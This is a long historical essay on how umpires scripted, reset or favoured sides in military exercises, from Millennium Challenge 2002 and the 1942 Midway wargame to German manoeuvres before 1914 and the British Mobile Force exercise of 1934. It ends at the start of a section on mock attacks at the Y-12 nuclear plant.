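The three questions about any reset are whether it was planned, how it was recorded and what was claimed afterward. Kernan had not planned this reset, but he had a sound reason for it. Zenko pointed out to Jones that about a fifth of the forces were training live and could not have continued realistically without the carrier group.

The control group handled the record much worse. It disguised a reset as an umpire's ruling by fitting its damage figures to the number of ships it needed. Zenko calls the exercise's shortcomings inevitable, partly because of Congress's demands. The demand for live troops did make some kind of reset likely, but the control group did not have to disguise it.

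Later records give an uneven account of Red's attack. In its 752-page final report, the command described how Red had caught Blue off guard. But Jones writes that it rated the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful", and that the public could not read the report for about a decade. Gallup and colleagues' timeline shows the carrier *Abraham Lincoln*'s group and the *Tarawa* amphibious group as "hit" on 27 July. The ships it lists as sunk during the exercise include destroyers, supply ships and high-speed vessels, but no carrier or amphibious ship. An officer who relied on that timeline in 2003 would not have learned that Red had crippled the landing force.

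Restoring the fleet did let the training continue, and Bell seems to have learned from his defeat. He told Zenko that the exercise was a "eureka" moment for red teaming, and he estimates he set up at least twenty red teams in later commands.

### Scripting the later fighting

Kernan told the reporters, "We did not preconceive anything." But in the final report, which Zenko quotes, the command wrote that it had limited Red's free play "to the point where the end state was scripted" and that the scripting "ensured a blue team operational victory". Kernan's statement and the report can both be true if he meant that nobody had settled the ending before play began. The command described a game that became more constrained as it went on, and Van Riper claimed only that the result had been fixed since at least 31 July. There is little sign that anyone planned the result before the exercise opened,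 although its terms already favoured Blue.

The 36-hour limit explains why the control group switched off Red's air defences before the landing, but not why it kept scripting events afterwards. Gallup and colleagues date the land assault to 30 July and show Blue's main effort moving to the protection of oil tankers from 2 August. Yet the control group was still scripting surrenders on 5 August and the enemy general's death on 9 August. The command explained in the final report that scripting made possible "transition operations", the phase that follows the main fighting. Blue had to win on time so that its staff could practise that phase. This is a reasonable way to run training, but it doesn't test whether Blue could have won.

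Restoring the fleet replaced the original result, but that result could still be recorded. In the later fighting, the control group often intervened before there was any result to record. Nobody knows whether Blue could have taken four defended islands, because it never had to try.

Van Riper questioned how anyone could use a scripted event to assess a concept. The concept here, rapid decisive operations, was a claim about defeating an enemy who resists. If the control group decides how much the enemy resists, Blue's success reflects that decision and provides very little evidence about the concept.

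His objection does not apply to everything the command was testing, however, and Kernan's distinction between an experiment and a contest is useful here. While flying on a C-17 from Norfolk on his way to the command ship *Coronado*, Bell did the final planning for the landings. A new communications system, which cost about $500,000, kept him in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders, and he was out of contact for only about fifteen minutes. A free enemy might have tried to jam the system, but otherwise the result is just as useful with a scripted enemy.

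### Claiming that the concepts worked

Officials claimed more than the exercise could support, with or without the reset. Zenko reports that senior officers told the press that all eleven major concepts had passed, while playing down what Red had achieved. The trade magazine SIGNAL wrote that the exercise had "tested and validated" the concepts. While analysts were still working through the results, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff predicted that the exercise would affect doctrine, training and organisation "like nothing else we've ever done" (Nextgov, *Assessing the challenge*, 2002).

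Kernan was more careful, naming four main themes and saying that only two were ready to go to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the senior officers who review what the armed forces need. From his other remarks, these were evidently a standing headquarters of 55 specialists who could join a commander at once in a crisis and a group that brought civilian agencies into military planning. He said effects-based operations "ain't ready yet" and called operational net assessment a great idea that still lacked the tools it needed. Rapid decisive operations depended on both of these concepts.

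The evidence for the standing headquarters was fairly good, because it had helped Bell's replacement staff get ready in time and that did not depend on how Red behaved. The evidence for the civilian group was weaker, because the control group had held back Red's early political manoeuvres for lack of civilian officials to deal with them.

*Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002), written by an analyst at the command, states the command's hypothesis that the US force of 2007 would be able to conduct rapid decisive operations against a determined enemy if a better joint headquarters used operational net assessment and effects-based operations. Two of these three components were not ready, so the exercise could not have confirmed the hypothesis. Myers acknowledged that US forces could not yet fight this way on the desired scale and that effects-based operations needed revamping. He still wrote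 that most participants considered the exercise a success, and he predicted that US forces would be able to fight this way within the decade if the military adopted the command's recommendations. The exercise does not support that prediction, because its ending was scripted.

Blue also probably didn't test effects-based operations much. Van Riper saw almost nothing but force, and the few leaflets and broadcasts that reached his side were crude. The control group's staff told him afterwards that Blue had produced many more messages, but that for some reason nobody had passed them on. Cash did mention pressure on the enemy's wealthy backers and a strike on the power supply for oil production. When a reporter asked whether the new systems had ever helped Blue act faster than the enemy could respond, Cash said yes, but made clear that it was a weak yes.

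Gallup and colleagues rejected an argument about the Navy's experimental sensors that resembled Kernan's distinction between a sound idea and inadequate tools. They called it "a faulty notion" and argued that an experiment cannot advance a concept if the equipment that the concept relies on does not work. By that reasoning, the command should have reported that it still did not know whether operational net assessment could work. Instead, in the summary of its final report, which the Hoover Institution hosts, the command called the exercise the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date".

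### What became of effects-based operations

In 2002 Kernan predicted that effects-based operations would become how the nation fought in future. Six years later, General James Mattis, who by then led the same command, banned the term. His *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations* ordered staff to stop using or promoting the concept, along with operational net assessment. He objected that both required knowledge of the enemy that nobody could obtain and promised a predictability that war does not allow. He kept some parts, including the study of how a society works and the analysis of closed systems such as power grids, where planners can measure the effect of an attack.

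Mattis also criticised how his command had handled new ideas. He accepted that most experiments fail, but wrote that it had been a mistake that "we fast-tracked some operational concepts" and let them gain influence before they were proven. That fits what happened after Millennium Challenge, but Mattis did not mention the exercise. He gave more weight to Israel's 2006 war against Hezbollah, arguing that reliance on these ideas had contributed to the Israeli army's poor performance.

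Supporters of the concept were not persuaded. Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009) argued that commanders had misapplied a good idea, and that the original version had never required perfect intelligence. The dispute partly followed service loyalties. The concept came from the Air Force in the 1990s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Assault on EBO*, while Mattis and Van Riper were both Marines. In the same magazine's *Improvisation Won't Do It*, which quotes Van Riper calling the concept "utter nonsense", defenders pointed to successes from the Gulf to Afghanistan. Mattis's order shows that the command abandoned the concept, but not what a fair test in 2002 would have found. Such a test might have settled some of the argument six years earlier.

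### Did the exercise foretell the Iraq war?

Jones argues that the surprise defeat foreshadowed the challenges US forces met in Iraq from 2003, and the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) repeats the claim. The exercise and the invasion were connected. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, asked Kernan afterwards what the exercise had taught that "we ought to apply to Iraq". Zenko writes that most participants thought the exercise resembled the invasion plan US Central Command was developing that summer.

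The game was a poor forecast of the 2003 Iraq war, though. Red won by firing large numbers of missiles at a fleet in narrow waters. Iraq did nothing of the kind, and US forces took Baghdad in about three weeks without losing a warship. Their worst difficulties came later, from insurgents and roadside bombs. Red's terrorist groups were the part of the game closest to that later fighting, but Van Riper reported that the control group never worked out the effects of most of their attacks, so the attacks did not slow Blue down.

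A weaker version of the claim is better supported. The exercise showed that a US headquarters could have an elaborate system for understanding its enemy and still miss an attack that the enemy had openly rehearsed. Cash's admission at the September briefing made this warning against overconfidence public six months before the invasion.

### What an honest design would have recorded

The command could have run much the same exercise and reported it honestly. Before play began, it would have written down that the landing would go ahead whatever happened at sea, told both commanders, and stated what result would make it abandon each concept. Cash claimed to work this way, saying that he tried hard to make concepts fail and that those he could not repair joined "the pile of good ideas that just didn't make it". The command would have needed to test fewer things at once, since it was also trying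 out 27 joint initiatives and 46 from the individual services. Gallup and colleagues recommended that the Navy choose a few initiatives, check the equipment beforehand and keep the planners involved until the analysis was finished.

The log for 27 July would have contained the losses the computers produced, the naval expert's ship-by-ship list and every known fault in the software. The staff could then have restored the fleet for the live landing and rerun the attack separately in simulation, with the ships beyond the horizon and their defences switched on. Several runs would have given a range of losses. Kernan told reporters he would prefer to run many such experiments this way, stopping, adjusting and repeating until he had the data. The log would also have recorded that Blue had not cleared the air route for the landing by the deadline and that the control group had cleared it instead.

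The ruling that Blue had bombed the last chemical weapons store without casualties shows how much a false record could hide. At the September briefing, Kernan and Cash described what appears to be the same strike as a serious mistake that would have spread the chemicals and killed civilians. Cash counted it as another failure of operational net assessment, which should have warned Blue beforehand. An accurate log would have included the release and the deaths on 5 August, when Bell could still have responded.

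## The Japanese wargame before Midway, 1942

In May 1942 the Japanese navy played through its plan to capture Midway, an American atoll in the central Pacific. Japan lost two aircraft carriers in the game on dice rolls. The chief umpire, a Japanese admiral, is said to have overruled the dice and saved one of them, much as the control group restored Blue's fleet in Millennium Challenge sixty years later. The other carrier reappeared in a later game. A month later, in the real battle, American dive-bombers wrecked both ships and two other Japanese carriers.

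The story depends on a witness who was wrong about other things, and the umpire may have been right to overrule the dice. Even so, writers on wargaming often use the story as a warning about umpires who can't accept bad news.

### The plan and its umpire

Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded Japan's Combined Fleet, wanted to attack Midway to draw the American carriers into battle. Others in the army and navy resisted until 18 April, when American aircraft launched from a carrier bombed Japan. Hanson (2016) describes the plan in *Improving Operational Wargaming*, a study written at the US Army's staff college. Vice Admiral Chuichi Nagumo's carriers would lead and disable Midway's airfield with one round of air strikes. Yamamoto would follow about 300 nautical miles behind, and troops would land three days after the first strike. The planners assumed that the American fleet would be at Pearl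 Harbor in Hawaii, would sail only once the attack began, and would then need three days to arrive.

From 1 to 4 May the commanders met aboard Yamamoto's flagship, the battleship *Yamato*, to test the plan. Each staff worked separately and sent messages by runner, to imitate the difficulty of controlling scattered fleets. Nagumo played himself, and an officer whose name is now lost commanded the American side. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, Yamamoto's chief of staff, ran the game as chief umpire, so he was judging a plan that his superior had championed and his own office was responsible for. The emperor approved the plan the day after the game ended.

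### Nine hits become three

The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!*, by curator Rob Doane, describes Ugaki's famous ruling on an American air attack. The American player sent bombers from Midway to attack Nagumo's carriers. An umpire rolled two dice and announced nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, so the *Akagi* survived. The *Kaga* still sank, but it returned in a later game about New Caledonia and Fiji.

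Accounts of the wargame differ in their details. Hanson notes that the original account has the *Akagi* slightly damaged, while later historians have it unharmed. He also writes that the *Akagi* was the ship Ugaki brought back, which must be a slip, since it never sank in Hanson's own account.

There is a good case for Ugaki's decision. The bombers in the game flew from land, and in the real battle the B-17s based at Midway bombed from high altitude while the ships below turned at speed. In the overview *Battle of Midway*, Cox (2017), director of the US Navy's history office, counts more than 320 bombs that B-17s dropped at Japanese ships without a hit. The Naval War College Museum therefore considers the ruling sound. Hanson, who is much harsher about the game, accepts that the umpire may have been right to correct the result.

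The rules may have been at fault, rather than an unlucky throw. The rules are lost, but if the number of hits was the total on the two dice, an average raid would score seven hits, and 10 throws out of 36 would give nine or more. That would be far too generous for high-level bombers, and an umpire who noticed it would have had good reason to change the rule. But he should have changed it for every raid, and preferably before the raid that sank two of his own side's carriers.

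One weakness in the museum's defence is that Ugaki could not have known in May how badly the B-17s would do in June. According to the museum, he also reasoned that the Americans would not be so aggressive and that the carriers could defend themselves if they were. The battle proved him wrong about both, so he may have reached a reasonable number through the overconfidence his critics complain about.

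Hits are a poor measure of what Midway's aircraft achieved. None of the aircraft hit a carrier, but Cox explains that their attacks, together with those of torpedo planes from the American carriers, lasted two and a half hours and kept the Japanese ships swerving and launching fighters. Meanwhile, the Japanese could not line up a counterstrike on their decks. If the game counted only hits, its score would not have reflected this effect, whether it was nine hits or three.

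The fleet seems to have still considered Midway's bombers a threat despite the ruling. An officer questioned after the war said the carrier force had expected attacks by aircraft from the island and feared dive-bombing most, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway Interrogation of Japanese Officials*.

### How far to trust Fuchida

The story comes from *Midway: The Battle That Doomed Japan*, which Mitsuo Fuchida wrote with Masatake Okumiya in 1951. Fuchida, who had led the air attack on Pearl Harbor, commanded the *Akagi*'s air group at the time of the game and attended all four days. No records of the game survived the war.

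The museum counts Fuchida as the only eyewitness who wrote about the game. Hanson identifies Okumiya as the umpire who awarded the nine hits, which would make him a better witness to the ruling than Fuchida. But Okumiya and Fuchida are coauthors of the same book, so it is weaker corroboration than two separate accounts would be.

Fuchida's account of the battle is unreliable. He wrote that the Japanese counterstrike aircraft were on deck, minutes from take-off, when the American dive-bombers arrived. Later research in the official records showed that the aircraft were still in their hangars, and Cox says they were more than 45 minutes from being ready. The museum adds that Fuchida misrepresented his actions at Pearl Harbor and falsely claimed to have been aboard the USS *Missouri* for Japan's surrender.

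Jonathan Parshall, who wrote the battle history *Shattered Sword* with Anthony Tully, made the case against Fuchida in *Reflecting on Fuchida, or "A Tale of Three Whoppers"* (2010). Bennett (2013), in *Research & Debate*, called the article "not sound" and objected that Parshall had set out to "bury Fuchida". Bennett was not very open-minded either. He announced his reply in *The US Naval War College Just Posted my Article on Fuchida* (2012), where he wrote that he had known there was no truth in Parshall's article.

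Polmar (2017), in *Direct from Genda*, took Bennett's side and presented a 1965 letter from Minoru Genda, Nagumo's air operations officer. One point in dispute was whether Fuchida had demanded another strike on Pearl Harbor. Genda wrote that there had been "no hot discussions" aboard the *Akagi*, though he did not know whether Fuchida had given an opinion. The letter supports Fuchida only if he never claimed there had been an argument.

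None of this concerns the wargame directly. Hanson notes in Fuchida's defence that many of the alleged falsehoods are about decisions during the battle. But the false story about the counterstrike and the story about the dice both favour the carrier force, in which Fuchida served. The first makes it look unlucky instead of slow, and the second puts blame on Yamamoto's headquarters. Fuchida was writing for Japanese readers who were angry with their wartime leaders, and Ugaki, who had died in August 1945, could not answer him.

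Parshall and Tully took the nine hits in *Shattered Sword* from Fuchida and Okumiya, so their book is not independent support for the story. Their acceptance of it is still weak evidence, because they were very suspicious readers and found no reason to reject it. StrategyPage's *Book Review* credits *Shattered Sword* with showing that Fuchida fabricated much of what he wrote. The ruling probably happened roughly as Fuchida and Okumiya describe, since Okumiya had little obvious reason to invent a result that he himself had announced and a superior had thrown out.

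### The American carriers ruled "impossible"

Cox's account is different and more damaging. He says the officer playing the Americans "did exactly what Nimitz did" (Admiral Chester Nimitz commanded the US Pacific Fleet). According to Cox, the results were very close to those of the real battle, but an umpire ruled the player's actions "impossible" and reversed the Japanese losses. Cox gives no source for this, although he praises *Shattered Sword* and takes most of his figures from it.

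Hanson describes an incident that he treats as separate from the nine hits. The American player's carriers appeared much earlier than expected, attacked Nagumo's exposed flank and badly damaged his ships. An umpire declared this impossible, moved the American carriers away and replayed the turn, although the player pleaded with him in tears. Hanson cites *Shattered Sword* and an essay by Masataka Chihaya that criticises the Japanese navy's habits of mind, but he does not explain how Chihaya knew what had happened in the game.

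So some evidence from outside Fuchida's book supports the second ruling, but it is weak, and "exactly" is an overstatement. Nimitz placed his carriers north-east of Midway because his codebreakers had told him the target and the approximate date. The player, who had no such information, at most thought of the same ambush.

If the incident happened, it matters more than the nine hits, because carrier-based dive-bombers destroyed Nagumo's fleet. The ruling would also be much harder to defend. An umpire can properly forbid a ship to travel faster than its engines allow, but the Americans could choose when to leave Pearl Harbor, and the Japanese plan only assumed that they would still be there. By calling an early arrival impossible, the umpire would have kept the game from testing the assumption that most needed it.

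Ugaki's diary ought to be the best check on both stories. The published translation, *Fading Victory*, covers October 1941 to August 1945, according to Kamikaze Images. Chihaya translated it, so he knew Ugaki's own words well. Hanson cites the diary for the wargames of February and late May, and as one of his sources for how little the May game changed the plan, but not for either ruling. The museum knows of no other account that confirms the story of the nine hits. The diary therefore does not seem to have settled whether either story is true. Even if it never mentions the rulings, that would prove little, because Ugaki may not have thought a changed dice roll worth writing down.

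### A game that changed almost nothing

Parshall and Tully object to the whole game, calling it "four days of scripted silliness" and "a mockery of professional staff work". Many officers had barely had time to read the plan. Fuchida remembered that one invasion after another, as far as Hawaii, succeeded "without the slightest difficulty" because Ugaki kept setting aside the umpires' rulings. Officers with doubts kept them to themselves. Yamamoto had reproached Nagumo for timidity after Pearl Harbor, and Nagumo said privately that he would rather die at Midway than be called a coward.

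Some of this again relies on Fuchida's testimony, but the navy's later behaviour independently supports the complaint. Even with Ugaki's reduced score, the fleet lost one of its six carriers in the game. Four days after the game ended, the Battle of the Coral Sea put two actual carriers out of action. Bombs had badly damaged the *Shokaku*, and the *Zuikaku* had lost too many aircraft to fight. The navy still followed the same plan with the remaining four carriers.

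The officers played the wargame again aboard the *Yamato* on 25 May. Steeljaw Scribe's *Countdown to Midway*, a blog history, reports that this session exposed a gap in the air search meant to find the American fleet. Nagumo's carriers sailed two days later. Hanson found no sign that anyone had re-examined the plan.

The May game produced one useful order. At the end, Yamamoto asked what Nagumo would do if American carriers surprised him while his aircraft were attacking Midway. Genda answered with a motto that meant, roughly, "We'll wipe them out!" Yamamoto was not satisfied and told Nagumo to keep half of his level bombers in reserve, armed with torpedoes. So Yamamoto had considered an ambush, whatever an umpire had ruled about it. But he gave the order only verbally. On 4 June Nagumo, not yet knowing that American carriers were near, had the reserve rearmed for a second attack on the island.

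The same navy had run a much better test eight months earlier. In September 1941 it played out the attack on Pearl Harbor, with the American side under Captain Kanji Ogawa, an intelligence officer who had served as naval attaché in Washington. His patrols found the Japanese fleet, and he broke up both waves of the attack and sank two carriers. The planners accepted that result and changed the plan so that the carriers would approach from the north and run south fast by night. When they played it again, the attack succeeded, though the Japanese side still lost a carrier and fifty aircraft. In a later game the planners learned that they had too few tankers to refuel the ships, and they found more.

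### An umpire who answers for the plan

Ugaki's two jobs are the best-established part of the Midway story, but holding both did not always lead him to protect a plan. He had favoured an attack on the British in India. According to the website Back to Normandy, he began a series of wargames aboard the *Yamato* on 20 February 1942, with officers of the Naval General Staff watching. Hanson reports that the games tested the Indian plan, that it did badly, and that the navy soon dropped it. An umpire with a stake in a plan can evidently let it fail. However, the Indian plan was Ugaki's own preference and one option among several. The Midway plan tested in May was his commander's, and the operation was close. His commander's gamble at Pearl Harbor had also succeeded against his critics' advice.

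The case doesn't show that Ugaki's double role led him to a wrong ruling, because his most famous ruling was probably more realistic than the dice result. It also doesn't show that the game caused Japan's defeat, since Nimitz's codebreakers would still have been reading Japanese signals if every umpire had been impartial.

Because the umpire was also Yamamoto's chief of staff, his ruling lost its value as evidence. An umpire from outside Yamamoto's staff could have made the same cut and written down that the rules overrated high-level bombers. Anyone who doubted him could have checked that reason against past raids on ships. No written reason from the chief of staff survives. His cut might have been a correction or a favour, and the officers in the room had little means of telling which.

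Ugaki could have avoided the problem by continuing the game twice, once from each score. Nagumo would have had five carriers left in one version and four in the other, the number he actually took to Midway.

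## Army manoeuvres in Germany before 1914 and in Britain in 1934

Ugaki, the chief umpire before Midway, was judging his commander's plan. Almost forty years earlier, German officers had a more awkward problem because their supreme commander, Emperor Wilhelm II, liked to take part himself. He commanded one side in the annual manoeuvres, which were large exercises with real troops, and in the map wargames that the General Staff prepared for him, and his side won because the officers deferred to their ruler. In Britain in September 1934, the umpires favoured the traditional infantry and cavalry over a new armoured force that had been outclassing them, at least partly to raise the spirits of the rest of the army.

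### An emperor who had to win

Wilhelm chose his senior generals himself and could end their careers. Mombauer, in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, writes that Wilhelm enjoyed interfering in manoeuvres despite an obvious lack of talent, and that his subordinates usually let him. But Count Waldersee, chief of the General Staff, the body that planned Germany's wars, criticised Wilhelm's performance at manoeuvres, and Wilhelm moved him to a corps command. The criticism was probably not the only reason, because Waldersee's political ambitions had also begun to look threatening, but other officers almost certainly saw the move as a warning.

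Waldersee's successor, Count Schlieffen, took no such risks. The evidence comes from the letters of Helmuth von Moltke, a long-serving aide to the Emperor and nephew of the field marshal of the same name. His widow published them as Moltke (1922), *Erinnerungen Briefe Dokumente 1877-1916*, to defend his reputation after Germany's defeat. Moltke's account is favourable to himself, and nobody else recorded its central conversation. But he described that conversation in a private letter three weeks later, and he worried about sending the letter by post.

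The Emperor wanted Moltke to replace Schlieffen. Moltke was reluctant, and on 7 January 1905 he went to the palace to explain why. He complained that the Emperor's wargames regularly ended after a few days of operations with the capture of 500,000 or 600,000 enemy soldiers. He said he could not run games like that, because the organisers restricted what the Emperor's opponent could do.

Moltke thought this would give everyone false ideas about war, but he was more worried about the officers taking part. They had lost interest because nothing they did affected the result, and it was becoming harder to find anyone willing to command against the Emperor. Worst of all, they were losing confidence in the Emperor. They reasoned that he was too clever to miss the arrangements, so he must want them.

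The Emperor answered that he had no idea the two sides were fighting on unequal terms. He told Moltke to instruct Schlieffen to treat him no better than his opponent in the next game. He may have been sincere, since Schlieffen did not need an order to let him win. According to Moltke, Schlieffen believed that an emperor could not lose to one of his own generals.

Moltke agreed with Schlieffen that the Emperor could not lose, but concluded that the Emperor should therefore direct the whole game instead of commanding a side, so that neither side's defeat would be his.

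The real manoeuvres had the same fault. At the most recent ones, the Emperor had dictated a corps commander's orders to him word for word. He admitted this and explained that the general had wanted to retreat, which would have meant no fighting that day. Moltke replied that the Emperor could have told the general he wished to see a battle and left him to plan it, or added something to the scenario that gave him a reason not to retreat. Either would still have scripted the battle, but the general would have had a decision to make. The whole army knew that the Emperor had overruled him.

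Moltke also pointed out that a corps commander might lead his corps against an opponent only once during his time in the post, usually for three days. If the Emperor took over for one of those days, the commander lost a third of his practice, and the Emperor would not command a corps in a real war anyway.

### Moltke's terms

Mombauer writes that Moltke made limits on the Emperor's role a condition of taking the job. His widow went further in her foreword to the letters, writing that he had accepted only on condition that the Emperor stay out of military command. Moltke's own account is milder. He refused to run the old kind of wargame and advised the Emperor not to command, but he proposed a trial in which he would plan that year's manoeuvres and the Emperor could choose someone else if they went badly.

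Moltke was in a good position to ask. He had the Emperor's trust and did not much want the post, so he had less to lose than an ambitious general. Schlieffen delayed his consent and then presented the Emperor with his own manoeuvre plan. In March the Emperor ordered him to leave the work to Moltke.

The trial took place near Koblenz from 13 to 15 September 1905. Moltke wrote the next day that the Emperor had not commanded a side, though he found it bitterly hard to hold back, and had not dictated the course of the fighting. The Emperor told Moltke he had never seen such realistic manoeuvres. He appointed Moltke chief of the General Staff on 1 January 1906, several months after the change began.

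The next manoeuvres, in Silesia, seem to have followed the same pattern. According to a September 1906 newspaper report, *German Maneuvers Brought to Close*, the Emperor spent ten hours on horseback and then lectured the commanders in the rain on what they had done well and badly. Moltke had told him that this closing discussion was the proper place for his opinions. According to the same report, the army felt that Moltke himself was on trial.

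### Did the Emperor still win in 1908?

Press accounts from 1908 appear to contradict all this. A telegram from Berlin, printed in the Taranaki Herald's *The German Manoeuvres* (1908), said the Emperor was in supreme command, first with the Reds and then with the Blues, and that "His side always won." The Bush Advocate's *German Military Manoevures* (1908) carried the same news and added a line about the Emperor directing a ballet. The Press Association's *German Army Manoeuvres* used almost identical words. All three appeared in New Zealand and evidently reproduced one cable, so they count as a single source.

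In a letter to his wife on 12 September, the day the first two newspapers printed the story, Moltke wrote that the Emperor had been in a good mood and had not intervened at all. Moltke had an interest in believing this, but he had been there and had no obvious reason to mislead her.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. In June the Auckland Star's *Frontier Manoeuvres* (1908) had announced that the Emperor would direct the manoeuvres, the role above both sides that Moltke had recommended. A director might well ride with each army in turn, and a correspondent could easily mistake this for commanding them. The cable is therefore weak evidence that the Emperor had gone back to leading a side.

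The results could still have been dishonest, because umpires can favour the side their ruler is watching even if he gives no orders. The Wairarapa Age's *The German Manoeuvres* (1908) suggested another motive, joking that the Red army represented the French and so "It would never have done for it to have won." The paper also quoted the *Daily Mail*'s correspondent, who had seen the Reds retreat in column along a straight road while three Blue brigades and most of the Blue artillery fired at them from 700 to 1,000 yards. The British press was criticising a rival army, but the details are specific. If they are accurate, the manoeuvres were still unrealistic three years after Moltke's reform, whoever was in command.

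### The British tank brigade before September 1934

In 1927 the British army formed the world's first armoured formation, as an experiment. In that year's main exercise it faced an infantry division under Major-General John Burnett-Stuart, which won narrowly by getting part of its force to the objective. Burnett-Stuart nevertheless said afterwards that the tank should be the main weapon on the battlefield and no longer just a support for infantry. In 1934 he designed the exercise that tank enthusiasts came to regard as a fraud, but his comments in 1927 make it hard to portray him as an enemy of tanks.

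By 1934 the British army had a permanent Tank Brigade under Percy Hobart, which practised driving around an enemy's front line to attack the headquarters and supplies behind it. The brigade did so well that troops without armoured vehicles complained that the exercises were set up for them to fail. They had some grounds for this. The historian John Plant argued in 2014 that the English exercises of the period were unrealistic because they had no minefields, demolished bridges or other obstacles that stop tanks in war.

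The brigade was nevertheless skilled. *Tanks Come Home* (1934), by Liddell Hart, a retired officer and journalist who campaigned for armoured forces, describes another of that year's exercises. The tanks drove openly by day to mislead the aircraft following them, hid in the early evening and moved again after midnight. By seven in the morning they were in woods thirty miles away. The medium tanks had covered about 100 miles in 24 hours, and aircraft searched the west of England for hours without finding them. The tanks were only one mile an hour slower at night than by day.

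### How the Mobile Force lost

For the September exercise, the army combined Hobart's tanks with a motorised infantry brigade and motorised artillery into a Mobile Force under George Lindsay. It faced an infantry division under Major-General John Kennedy, a horse cavalry brigade and two armoured car units. Burnett-Stuart thought the armoured troops had been neglecting supply, and he set them a task that would expose this. They had to make a long approach march, cross a defended canal, raid several targets near Amesbury in Wiltshire and then still be fit to fight a battle.

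He also fixed the start at two in the morning on 19 September, which left four hours of darkness. The Tank Brigade usually moved at about eight miles an hour, so it could cover at most 32 miles before dawn, while the motorised infantry had to drive fifty miles to reach the canal. The tanks could not finish the approach in darkness, which was their best protection against aircraft.

Lindsay made matters worse. He had no headquarters staff and relied on officers from the two brigades, some of whom disliked each other. Illness in his family also distracted him. His first plan was to send fast mixed columns to seize the canal crossings, bring the medium tanks over as they arrived and raid at dawn the next day. Hobart refused because this would split up his brigade. The next plan was a wide march around the enemy, with a day in hiding before the raids. Burnett-Stuart doubted that the force could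 supply itself on the march, and Lindsay's headquarters changed the plan again. The infantry would now take the crossings on the first day, the tanks would follow that night, and the commanders would decide about the raids later.

The infantry captured the crossings easily, but aircraft bombed them while they waited for the tanks. By the time the tanks arrived, the enemy knew where the attack was coming from. On the afternoon of 20 September the umpires ruled that air attacks had forced the Mobile Force to withdraw. Kennedy sent his cavalry and armoured cars to lay mines and block the roads behind the force. It broke into small groups, and most of the obstacles failed to stop them. At one point Hobart found the exercise so farcical that he almost refused to go on.

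### Was the Mobile Force meant to fail?

In his 1959 history of the Royal Tank Regiment, Liddell Hart argued that biased rules had caused the defeat, and that the defeat had set back both armoured forces and Lindsay's career. J. P. Harris, who reexamined the episode in 1995, agreed that the umpires were partial, and wrote that the purpose of this bias was to restore the morale of the troops without tanks. He did not accept that the exercise turned the General Staff against armour.

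Hobart is the most telling witness because he had every reason to be angry, yet he later played down the rigging and defended the umpires. He wrote that the authorities had been confident his brigade's morale would survive whatever they did to it, and he agreed. His account is strong evidence that somebody meant to help the other side, though it doesn't show who gave the instruction or which rulings it affected.

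Much of what Burnett-Stuart did was fair. An armoured force raiding deep into enemy territory needs fuel, may have to cross a canal and will meet mines, and earlier exercises had largely spared the tanks these problems. A restrictive timetable was not unusual. The RAF's *Some Lessons of the Air Exercises 1930*, by an officer on one side's staff, described that year's exercises as the service's first to give both commanders complete freedom. In earlier large exercises, the attackers had followed a fixed timetable so that the organisers could test the defence.

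The ruling on air attack is harder to assess. Bombers had found the infantry at the canal, so it was plausible that they would find the tanks in daylight too. But the force was exposed in daylight because of the late start and a plan that Burnett-Stuart had helped to change. A fair report would have attributed the defeat to those conditions. Burnett-Stuart instead humiliated Lindsay at the debriefing. He also praised Hobart, who commanded the tanks, which would have been odd if he had wanted to discredit tanks.

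The evidence best supports the view that the exercise was a hard test that also involved favouritism. It showed that Lindsay's improvised headquarters could not control the Mobile Force, but not whether the force would have got through with a full night's darkness and neutral umpires.

### What each army did next

Moltke could fix the problem in Germany by taking the Emperor out of the game. Removing one person would not have worked in Britain, because the bias came from the choice of start time, the wish to encourage the infantry and the umpires' sympathies. Schlieffen's only aim was to keep the Emperor from losing, but the British organisers at least had an aim that someone could have stated in advance and weighed against the value of a fair result.

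The Emperor's easy victories in wargames are only weakly connected to Germany's failure in 1914, because Moltke, who took the gamble that failed, had never believed in the wargames. He had told the Emperor in 1905 that the next war would be a long struggle against a whole nation, which no single battle would settle. 1914-1918-online's *Moltke, Helmuth Johannes Ludwig von* recounts that he nevertheless tried to defeat the French army in a rapid campaign in 1914, and that the campaign failed in September.

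The General Staff also held more serious games, in which the Emperor did not play. Halstead describes how Schlieffen tested his idea of a sweep through Belgium in 1905, for a war against France alone. His senior officers prepared four French counterattacks and played three, then revised the French plans and played again. But Schlieffen commanded the German side himself, and the historian Gross argues that Schlieffen left out the French reply he thought most dangerous. If Gross is right, Schlieffen harmed this test more by protecting his own idea than deference to the Emperor could have.

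Moltke had persuaded the Emperor to stop commanding in manoeuvres, but the Emperor still had the power to command. On 1 August 1914, according to Moltke's widow, he gave an order over Moltke's head that endangered the army's whole deployment.

In Britain, the exercise had little effect on policy. In October 1934, a month after the Mobile Force's defeat, the head of the army, Archibald Montgomery-Massingberd, still decided to form a permanent mobile division. A year later, the United Press Association's *Mechanised Units* reported that the Army Council was experimenting with divisions of tanks, mechanised cavalry and artillery.

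Lindsay bore most of the consequences. Montgomery-Massingberd still trusted him, but Lindsay's reputation never recovered and he lost his influence over mechanisation. Harris considers him the most clear-sighted of the tank advocates because he wanted tanks to fight as part of a division with its own infantry and artillery. Harris also believes Lindsay's views led Montgomery-Massingberd to create the mobile division.

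## Mock attacks on US nuclear sites

In the British exercise of 1934, the umpires favoured one side after play had begun. At Y-12, a US nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the home side got help before the test began. In June 2003, two people on the guards' side watched computer simulations of the mock attacks a day in advance.

The event was a force-on-force test, in which a mock attack team tries to get past a site's guards and reach vital equipment or nuclear material. The guards are the home side and the attack team is the opposing force. Both sides now usually carry weapons fitted with lasers, and sensors on their gear register hits. Referees called controllers follow the players. The Energy Department tests its weapons plants, where contractors supply the guards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent federal agency, tests the power reactors it licenses companies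 to run.

### Leaked attack plans at Y-12

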